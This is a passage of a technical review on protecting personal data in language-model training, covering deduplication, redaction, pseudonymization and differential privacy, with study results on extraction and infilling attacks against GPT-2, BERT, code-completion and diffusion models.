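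A more basic limit is that these retraining experiments measured long passages. Kandpal and colleagues chose a length of 400 characters because the exact deduplication method leaves repeats shorter than 50 tokens in place. The twentyfold reduction is strong evidence about copied paragraphs but very little evidence about a phone number of six or ten tokens.

Duplicates matter in fine-tuning data too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared ways to predict which passages a model will memorize. On the Enron emails and a set of chatbot conversations, counts of exact and near-duplicates, combined with features of the text, predicted memorization in two small autoregressive models better than the models' losses and gradients did.

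### Near-duplicates that slip through

Exact deduplication can miss a repeated passage if a few words differ between copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested whether such changes also stop a model from memorizing the passage. The researchers wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten copies of each into books, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. In some versions, they replaced a few tokens in each copy after the first. They measured memorization by the AUC of a membership inference attack on the original passage.

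| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Near-copies with four tokens replaced still had about 90% of the effect of identical copies (a rise of 0.28 over a single copy, compared with 0.31). When the researchers spaced the four changes evenly, the AUC was still 0.86, even though the longest run shared by any two copies averaged 41 tokens, too short for a 50-token filter to catch.

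Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues sampled passages that occurred at least 32 times in the Pile and found that almost 30% also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Communications*, found that passages with 1,000 exact duplicates had more than 20,000 inexact ones, according to Ntumba (2026) in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*.

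Some researchers would go further and remove documents that have the same meaning in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, such documents come to have the same effect on training. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) looked at code that a model had rewritten in different words but with the same function. On average, the originals had 83 training examples with a similar meaning, compared with 14 for ordinary code, but hardly any with similar text. Removing paraphrases might therefore reduce this kind of memorization, but it would do little to prevent a model from memorizing a phone number that recurs in documents about unrelated subjects.

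### What carries over to infilling

Removing duplicates should reduce memorization in infilling models too. In von Arx and Dieudonné's controlled experiment, extraction rose with the number of copies after both left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle training. T5's results were less regular. But no published study appears to have trained a masked language model or a masked diffusion model on the same data with and without duplicates and compared how much an attacker could extract, so the case for deduplicating their training data rests on evidence from other kinds of model.

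Even perfect removal of duplicate documents would leave personal data that recurs in different documents. Suppose Mira Tolland ends 300 work emails with the same signature:

Mira Tolland, Accounts, Northquay, 555 0142

If each email has a different body of 200 tokens and the signature takes 20, two emails share 16 of their 416 distinct five-token runs. Their similarity is 0.04, so MinHash will not pair them. The exact method does not remove the signature either, because it is shorter than 50 tokens. All 300 copies of Mira's number therefore stay in the training data. If Northquay adds a 60-token legal notice below every signature, the shared run grows to 80 tokens and the exact method deletes all but one copy.

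The surviving copies may help an infilling attacker more than a prefix attacker when the identifying words come after the number. If the signature read "555 0142, Mira Tolland, Northquay", the text before the number would differ in every email, but the text after it would always be the same. A model that fills the gap from both sides would have 300 training examples with the same words next to the number. This prediction is based on how the models work, and nobody has tested it.

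One remedy is to count repeats of personal data instead of repeats of passages. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes two versions of this for emails: dropping every message with a repeated address, or deleting only the headers that contain repeated addresses. The second version would need to be extended to cover signatures. Both versions require the developer to find the personal data first, at which point the developer could redact it instead.

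Training for several passes also repeats a document, even if the data contains only one copy. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a small autoregressive model regenerated training text, whether or not the text had duplicates. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass increased copying in both models trained on deduplicated data, but not in the model trained on the original data.

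When a masked diffusion model trains on ten copies of a document for five passes, the document gets 50 different random masks, and the model predicts any given token about 25 times. Deduplication cuts this to five masks and two or three predictions. The reduction is also tenfold in an autoregressive model, from 50 predictions per token to five. After deduplication, the masked diffusion model still has several chances to learn a phone number from a single email, each with different surrounding words visible.

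Deduplication might help more with a BERT model whose blanks are fixed in advance, as in the clinical models that Lehman and colleagues trained. If each document has one set of blanks, a given word has a 15% chance of being hidden, however many passes training takes. If the document appears ten times, each copy with its own blanks, the chance that at least one copy hides the word rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

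Wang and Asokan found high recall with targeted infilling after fine-tuning LLaDA for five passes over Enron emails, but they did not test how recall depended on repetition. Addresses that recur across many emails could account for much of it. Repeating the attack after fine-tuning on a version of the emails in which each address occurs only once would show how much protection deduplication could offer.

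### Detecting personal data

Redaction removes even the last copy, provided that the developer finds it. For large collections, developers usually search with a named-entity recognition program, or tagger, which is a model trained on labelled text to mark names, places, organizations and so on. Another program then replaces each marked item with a placeholder. Lukas and colleagues combined two taggers to cover 21 kinds of item and used the same placeholder for every kind.

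Taggers miss some personal data. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers in clinical text. They also cite research on court cases, in which taggers found 84% to 93% of the personal data after training on human annotations and 77% without such training. They add that no public tagger marks descriptions of a person's appearance, which can help identify someone when combined with other details.

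A recall of 97% protects a frequently mentioned person less than it seems to. If a hospital's records name Mira Tolland 20 times and the tagger misses each mention independently, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

In practice, the tagger's misses are probably not independent. A tagger that fails to recognize an unusual surname may fail every time, which leaves a few people almost unprotected. The developer can reduce this risk by searching the whole collection for every item the tagger finds. Once the tagger has marked 555 0142 in one email, a simple text search can remove the number from the other 299.

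### What redaction prevented and what it cost

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on court cases, with and without redaction, and ran all their attacks on both versions.

| Measure | Original text | Redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 0% |
| Reconstruction, accuracy | 18% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates, accuracy | 70% | 1% |
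| Membership inference, AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The 1% in the inference attack is what blind guessing would achieve. The zeros may understate leakage, because the researchers used the same taggers to redact the training data and to find personal data in the model's output. If the taggers missed a name in the training text, they would probably miss it again when the model leaked it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that redaction cannot fully prevent leakage. Testing against names marked by people would be fairer.

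Membership inference still worked fairly well on the redacted model. An attacker could often tell that a particular case was in the training data, even if they couldn't recover any names from it.

Redaction also made the model worse at predicting unseen text. Perplexity was 9 for the model trained on the original cases and 16 for the one trained on redacted cases. When the researchers masked the personal data in the first model's output, its perplexity rose to 14, so most of the difference seems to come from losing names and places. That part of the increase is hard to avoid, because redaction is meant to stop the model from predicting people's names well.

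### Redacted training text and redacted releases

"Redacted" can describe the text a model trained on or the copy an attacker holds. These two kinds of redaction offer very different protection against infilling.

| Model trained on | Attacker holds | What infilling can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Redacted text | Items that the tagger missed elsewhere, and guesses |
| Original text | Redacted text | Any personal data that the model memorized |

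Suppose a hospital replaces Mira Tolland's phone number with a placeholder throughout its notes, then trains a model on them. The model cannot have memorized the number, whether it is autoregressive, masked or diffusion-based, because the number was not in the training data. If an attacker prompts the model to fill the gap, the most likely output is the placeholder, since that is what appeared there in training. Forcing the model to output a number would produce a guess.

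This protection is incomplete. The number may remain in another note, or it may have appeared in public text used to train the model before the hospital fine-tuned it. An attacker can also use a name the tagger missed to guess an email address that follows the usual company format.

If the hospital trains the model on the original notes and redacts them only before sharing them with researchers, the model may still have the number memorized. The redacted notes also give an attacker the rest of the passage and mark exactly where the personal data belongs. Wang and Asokan's targeted infilling attack assumes this situation, and LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the email addresses under these conditions.

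A label such as "phone number" in the shared redacted copy also shows what kind of information was removed, although the surrounding words often make that obvious. It is safer to train the model only on the redacted copy, or to keep any model trained on the originals away from people who might obtain the redacted copy.

There is little direct evidence on how redacting training data affects masked models. Nakamura and colleagues included a BERT model trained on redacted records, but their attack barely worked even on the version trained on unredacted records, so there was almost no leakage for redaction to prevent.

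### Replacing real names with invented ones

A developer can replace each real name with an invented one instead of a placeholder. This is called pseudonymization, and it keeps the text natural. If a hospital changes "Mira Tolland" to "Ines Corbay" in a note, an infilling attack may recover "Ines Corbay" from the model, who does not exist. Pseudonymization also makes real names that the tagger missed harder to exploit, because an attacker who recovers one cannot easily tell it from the invented ones.

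Replacing a person's name with the same pseudonym throughout the training data preserves the links between their records. Lukas and colleagues warn that an attacker could recover the pseudonym in many passages and combine the facts around it to identify the person. Choosing a new pseudonym for each mention would break those links and stop any one name from recurring hundreds of times, but it would make the records less coherent.

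The privacy benefit of replacing names before training is hard to measure. In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing*, Vakili and Dalianis (2023) tested whether membership inference could measure it. They used a clinical BERT model from Lehman and colleagues, which had been trained on hospital notes with invented names. They then made a second version of the notes with different names and treated it as the confidential original. This simulated a hospital that had replaced every name before training, so the model could not leak any name from the "original".

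They ran the attack that Mireshghallah and colleagues had developed on sentences containing names:

| Sentences that the attacker tested | AUC | Training sentences found |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as in the training data | 0.882 | 56.6% |
| With the "original" names | 0.865 | 54.8% |

Changing every name made almost no difference to the membership inference attack, because it relied on the rest of the sentence, which was the same in both versions. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that membership inference is a poor way to measure how well pseudonymization protects names. The redacted GPT-2 model showed a similar problem, with a membership AUC of 0.82 even though extraction attacks recovered no names.

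The high AUC still shows a real risk, because replacing the name does not stop someone with a patient's original note from learning that the hospital used it for training.

A test of whether the name itself leaked must hold the rest of the sentence constant. Lukas and colleagues describe a suitable version of their inference game, in which the attacker receives two sentences that differ only in one piece of personal data and must say which was in the original text. With a masked or diffusion model, the attacker could hide the name and compare the probabilities the model gives the two candidates. If pseudonymization has worked, the real name should get the higher probability no more often than it does with a model that never trained on the notes.

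## Differential privacy under each training objective

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training record can change the finished model, whatever the record contains. Deduplication and redaction, by contrast, only work on text that a program recognizes as a repeat or as personal data. If Mira Tolland's phone number is in one email, the DP limit applies even if a redaction program would have missed the number. The limit also holds for every way of querying the model, including infilling, but it weakens quickly when the same number appears in several records.

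### The definition

A training algorithm M takes a dataset and returns a model, with some randomness along the way. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one record appears in only one of them. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with Mira's email in the data as without it. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981. A nonzero δ lets the probability exceed that limit by up to δ. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ε below 1 as strong and one below 10 as reasonable, and recommends keeping δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

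### DP-SGD, step by step

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and calculates the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to reduce the loss. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits each record's influence on that change and then hides what remains under noise:

1. The program draws a random batch, including each of the N records with probability B/N, where B is the intended batch size.
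2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by B.
5. It uses the result to update the weights.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the gradient from Mira's email has length 4. Clipping divides that gradient by 4 but leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Adding or removing her email can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, and with σ = 1 the noise in each coordinate also has a standard deviation of 1.

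Each update adds to the privacy loss, and a program called an accountant tracks the total. For 1,000 updates with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 10. A better theorem, which allows an extra one-in-a-million failure probability, gives about 1.8. Modern accountants give even lower totals, partly because they consider that each record is in only some of the batches.

### Every prompt and every mask

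These steps don't depend on the training objective. The loss in step 2 can come from predicting the next token, predicting masked tokens as in BERT, filling in a missing middle section, or filling masks at a random masking level. The privacy accounting is the same for each objective as long as the program clips each record's gradient and adds the same noise.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt either. Suppose an attacker masks the number in Mira's email and has the model fill the gap. The answer depends only on the model's weights, the attacker's choices and chance. The definition limits how much her email can change the probability of any set of weights, so it also limits how much the email can change the probability of any answer computed from them. Ponomareva and colleagues call this property post-processing. The limit holds even if the attacker tries a million masks, changes the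 number of decoding steps, or downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on other data. It also holds if the attacker has every other record in the dataset.

A differential privacy guarantee for a whole text requires all masked versions of it to count as one record. In the clinical BERT experiments, Lehman and colleagues prepared three copies of each note with different blanks. If a developer ran DP-SGD on such data with each copy as a separate record, a guarantee of ε = 8 per copy would weaken to ε = 24 for the note. Combining the gradients from the three copies and clipping the result once avoids this. The same applies to several cuts of one document in fill-in-the-middle training, or several masks of one text in a diffusion model's batch. Drawing a new mask each time the text comes up needs no correction, because the text still contributes one clipped gradient per update.

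The tokenizer also needs protection if the developer builds its vocabulary from private text, since a rare surname could become its own token. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes private versions of the vocabulary-building step for BERT and T5.

### A limit on guessing a phone number

The definition also limits how often an attack can succeed. Take S to be the set of models from which the attacker obtains the right answer. Then

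success with the record ≤ e^ε × success without the record + δ

If Mira's seven-digit number appears only in one email, a model trained without that email reveals nothing about it. Suppose the attacker's other information, including the redacted email, doesn't favour any number either. A guess is then right one time in ten million. At ε = 8, training on the email can raise the chance to at most

2,981 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 0.03%

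plus δ. An attacker who can check 100 answers by dialling them has at most a 3% chance that one is right.

If the number is in two emails, we have to apply the definition twice, once for removing each email. The factor becomes e^8 × e^8 = e^16, or about 8.9 million, and the limit rises to 89%. This extension to several records is called group privacy. The table gives the limit for a seven-digit number, ignoring δ.

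| Records containing the number | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.004% | No limit |
| 8 | 89% | No limit |

The δ term also grows. For a group of k records, the formula that Jagannatha and colleagues use multiplies δ by k × e^((k−1)ε). For two records at ε = 8, that factor is 5,962. An original δ of one in a million becomes 0.6%, but one in 10,000 becomes 60%, which leaves no useful limit when added to the 89%.

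These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may succeed far less often. Deduplication still matters with differential privacy, because removing the second copy of an email lowers the limit at ε = 8 from 89% to 0.03%.

The limit also gives little protection to data that is easy to guess. An attacker who knows the first three digits has only 10,000 numbers to choose from, and the limit at ε = 8 rises to 30%. With 100 candidates, ε = 8 sets no limit. For a diagnosis that one patient in 20 has, even ε = 3 allows nearly certain success.

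### Choosing what counts as a record

Deduplication would not remove Mira's number from the signatures of her 300 emails. If each email is a record, the guarantee at ε = 8 provides no meaningful protection for the number. The developer can instead apply the guarantee to each user, treating all of Mira's emails as one record and clipping their combined gradient. The limit then returns to 0.03%, provided the number appears nowhere else.

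Her number probably appears elsewhere, because colleagues quote her signature when they reply. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a stricter scheme that attributes each email to everyone who sent or received it, then keeps only a few emails per person for training. Even this scheme doesn't account for emails in which two colleagues share her number without including her. The underlying problem, as Lukas and colleagues explain, is that differential privacy protects the people who contributed the data, who are not always the people the data is about.

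Protecting larger units also requires more data. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of the units being protected. No hospital group has enough hospitals to make the hospital the protected unit, though it might have enough patients to protect each patient. Lukas and colleagues had the same difficulty with court cases. Their set of 1,268 cases, in which people had marked the personal data, was too small to train a model that was both reasonably private and useful.

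### GPT-2: less leakage, but not zero

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 8, with individual records as the protected unit. To test for extraction, they generated about four million tokens from each model without a prompt and searched the output for personal data from the training text. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

| Data | Recall without DP | Recall with DP | Precision without DP | Precision with DP |
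|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The headline figure of about 3% is for the court cases. On the reviews, private training only halved the leakage.

Repetition probably explains part of the remaining leakage, since items that occurred once in the training text sometimes leaked from the ordinary models but never from the private ones. The type of data also mattered. The private model trained on emails never produced a real phone number, but it did produce email addresses of about the same length in tokens. Lukas and colleagues point out that the addresses typically resemble their owners' names, so the model may have guessed some of them.

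An attacker given a redacted passage and 100 candidate names chose the right one 8.3% of the time on court cases, 3.8% on emails and 4.3% on reviews, compared with 1% for random guessing. With 500 candidates, the attacker was right 3.7% of the time on court cases, almost 19 times the rate for guessing. Membership inference on the same model did no better than chance, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that nothing leaked.

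The candidate attack ranks names using the text on both sides of the gap, so it is fairly close to targeted infilling. An informed attacker using it can still get some help from a private autoregressive model, though the attack's accuracy is far below the 70% it reaches on the undefended model.

Private training and redaction also worked well together. On the court cases, the combination reduced extraction to zero, the candidate attack to 1% and membership inference to chance. Perplexity was 16, the same as with redaction alone. The extraction result has the weakness described earlier, because the same taggers redacted the text and searched the output.

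### BERT: the damage can look like privacy

Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on hospital notes at several noise levels, with δ at one in a million and at most 50 passages per patient. In the table, ε and BERT's loss are for one pass over the data. The leakage value is the maximum across three passes, under an attack that uses the model's attention weights.

| Noise σ | ε | BERT's loss on hidden words | Leakage, BERT | Leakage, GPT-2 |
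|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 6.15 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 5.65 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 3.82 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | Very large | 2.00 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Almost zero (10⁻²⁰) | No useful guarantee | 0.75 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Before any training on the notes, BERT's loss was 3.49. The two models with a meaningful ε ended with a higher loss, so private training had made BERT worse at modeling hospital notes. The researchers conclude that private training can improve a clinical model while keeping leakage low, but the models that improved had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

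Noise does not explain most of the drop in leakage. The strongest attack had found leakage of up to 7% on the undefended GPT-2, while leakage was around 2% with hardly any noise. Clipping, the cap of 50 passages per patient, or the shorter training may have caused most of the drop. BERT and GPT-2 leaked similar amounts under these conditions, so there is little sign that the masked objective gave extra protection.

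The low values of ε also apply only to single passages. For a patient with 50 passages, even the noisiest model has an ε of about 11, and the formula for δ gives a value above 1, which provides no privacy guarantee. Clipping each patient's combined gradient would have protected patients directly.

Diera and colleagues used differential privacy to train only the last layer and the classifier of two BERT models, one that sorts emails (ε = 9.79) and one that sorts blog posts (ε = 7.38). Compared with ordinary training of the same layers, accuracy fell from 86% to 68% on the emails and from 50% to 36% on the blog posts. The text the models generated also became much less coherent and varied.

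That damage makes their low extraction rates hard to interpret. The private model produced 0.8% of the people's names found only in the emails, while a BERT never trained on the emails produced 4.1%. A model can't leak less about the emails than one that wasn't trained on them, so the drop below 4.1% must come from worse text generation. This weakness might matter less to an attacker who needs only one blank filled, but Diera and colleagues did not test that.

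A masked model can remain accurate under differentially private training. *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022) cites a large-scale experiment in which BERT trained with DP-SGD predicted hidden words about as well as ordinary BERT. Large batches may partly explain this result, because they spread the same noise over more records.

### Fill-in-the-middle code completion

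In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter fill-in-the-middle model, on private code from the software company JetBrains. They trained only a small set of added weights, which reduces the total noise. The final ε was about 30.

A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.901 against the ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.606 against the private one. On an overlap score for code completion quality, the original model scored 69.3, the ordinary fine-tuned model 75.3 and the private model 74.8. The private model trailed the ordinary fine-tuned model by more on the other two quality measures, beyond the reported margins of error, but still clearly beat the original.

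The comparison is seriously flawed because the private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the drop in AUC may come from the smaller training set. Isolating the effect of differential privacy would require a third model, trained on the same 80,000 examples without noise. The researchers present the difference in data as a strength, since the private model learned so much from so little.

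The formal guarantee at ε = 30 is also weak for short secrets. The factor e^30 is about ten trillion, so the guarantee puts no limit on the chance of extracting a phone number, even one that appears in only one example. A random 128-bit access key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the limit is still tiny for a key in one or two examples, but there is no limit for a key in three. Grigorenko and colleagues did not try to extract anything from the model, with or without the code after the gap.

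### T5 and diffusion models

The 2023 survey also covers a version of T5 pre-trained with differential privacy. The survey reports that pre-training showed no large loss in performance or speed, and that the model could still be fine-tuned to high accuracy. These results are encouraging for models that fill gaps of several tokens, but they don't measure how much data an attacker could extract.

No published study appears to have trained a masked diffusion language model with DP-SGD and then tried to extract personal data from it. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee would apply to such a model, but how much quality the model would lose is unknown. *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses earlier work with images to suggest that text diffusion models may tolerate DP-SGD's noise better than autoregressive models, and compares the two for generating private synthetic text.

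Masked diffusion may be difficult to train with differential privacy. It seems to need more computation than next-token training to reach the same loss, and every extra update requires either more noise or a larger ε. The training loss also gives a large weight to texts with few blanks, so clipping may remove much of what the model would have learned from them. Averaging the gradients from several masks of a text before clipping would make the text's gradient steadier without weakening the privacy guarantee, but each mask takes another pass through the model.

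*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the privacy mechanism to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A guided diffusion algorithm then turns the noisy embeddings back into text. A hospital could release the synthetic notes and keep the model private, so attackers could not query it. The guarantee also covers the synthetic notes because post-processing preserves differential privacy, but its strength still depends on the chosen ε and protected unit.

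### The cost in computation and facts

Private training is slow, mainly because the program has to clip every record's gradient separately. Private training also needs larger batches and more tuning. Memory is less of an obstacle, because *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced a way to clip gradients that uses almost the same amount of memory as ordinary training.

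*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) studied private training with BERT's objective and one text per person. According to Grigorenko and colleagues, Google's researchers then used these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with ε = 2. It was the first language model of that size trained privately from scratch.

VaultGemma shows how a fairly strict privacy guarantee reduces a model's factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles. They then split each article into claims and checked these against Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

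| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1B, ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1B, no DP | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2B, no DP | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B, no DP | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Gemma 2 was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, so neither is a perfect comparison. The result for GPT-2 XL is more striking, because VaultGemma did no better than it on the science articles, which were all written after 2020, even though GPT-2 XL dates from 2019.

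Differential privacy did less harm in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of GPT-J's claims about AI topics were correct. This rose to 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 33.8% with differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the stricter setting produced no measurable gain. Perplexity did not reveal the loss of accuracy. On the science articles, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims.

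Models learn phone numbers as they learn other facts, so experiments on how models learn facts are also informative about privacy. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a set of invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With differential privacy at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

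This is much better protection than group privacy guarantees, since the formal limit is meaningless for 60 records at ε = 13. But there were only five facts at each frequency, and Lukas and colleagues found leaks at ε = 8. The names in their court cases may have been more frequent or easier to guess than an invented capital.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Most words in an email are harmless, so some researchers have tried to concentrate the protection on the sensitive ones. In *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a detector to mark sensitive tokens and multiply the loss on most other tokens by about 0.2. They then clip each record's whole gradient and add noise as usual, but only for a few passes after an earlier round of training.

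Weighting the tokens before clipping keeps the guarantee for this last phase, because a record can still change the sum by at most C. But the weights have to be chosen without looking at other people's records. Yu and colleagues also correct the detector by hand between passes, using a sample of the training text, so one record could affect how the program weights others, which their privacy accounting doesn't cover.

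The earlier training is a bigger problem. To measure memorization, Yu and colleagues inserted the sentence "My ID is 341752" into the training data ten times and ranked the number against all other six-digit numbers. An exposure of 19.9 means the number ranked first out of a million, and each one-point drop in exposure doubles its rank. The table gives their results for the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

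| Training | Relative computation | Perplexity | Exposure | Guarantee for a whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | None |
| Ordinary, then token-weighted | 2.6 | 21.0 | 3.0 | None |
| On redacted text, then token-weighted | 2.6 | 22.6 | 2.2 | None for the first phase |
| DP-SGD throughout | 40 | 27.1 | 1.4 | ε = 2.58 |

The token-weighted phase reduced exposure with a small fraction of the overhead of full DP-SGD, but adding noise later does not make the earlier training differentially private. Yu and colleagues list the third method as differentially private with ε below 2.58, but that guarantee covers only its second phase. In the first phase, the model could have memorized anything the detector missed, along with the rest of each passage.

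The low exposure also depends on the detector. For the token-weighted methods, Yu and colleagues assumed that the detector had labelled the ID number correctly. It is unclear how much the weights helped, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't target the parameters that store the number. A short phase of noisy training without the weights might have worked as well.
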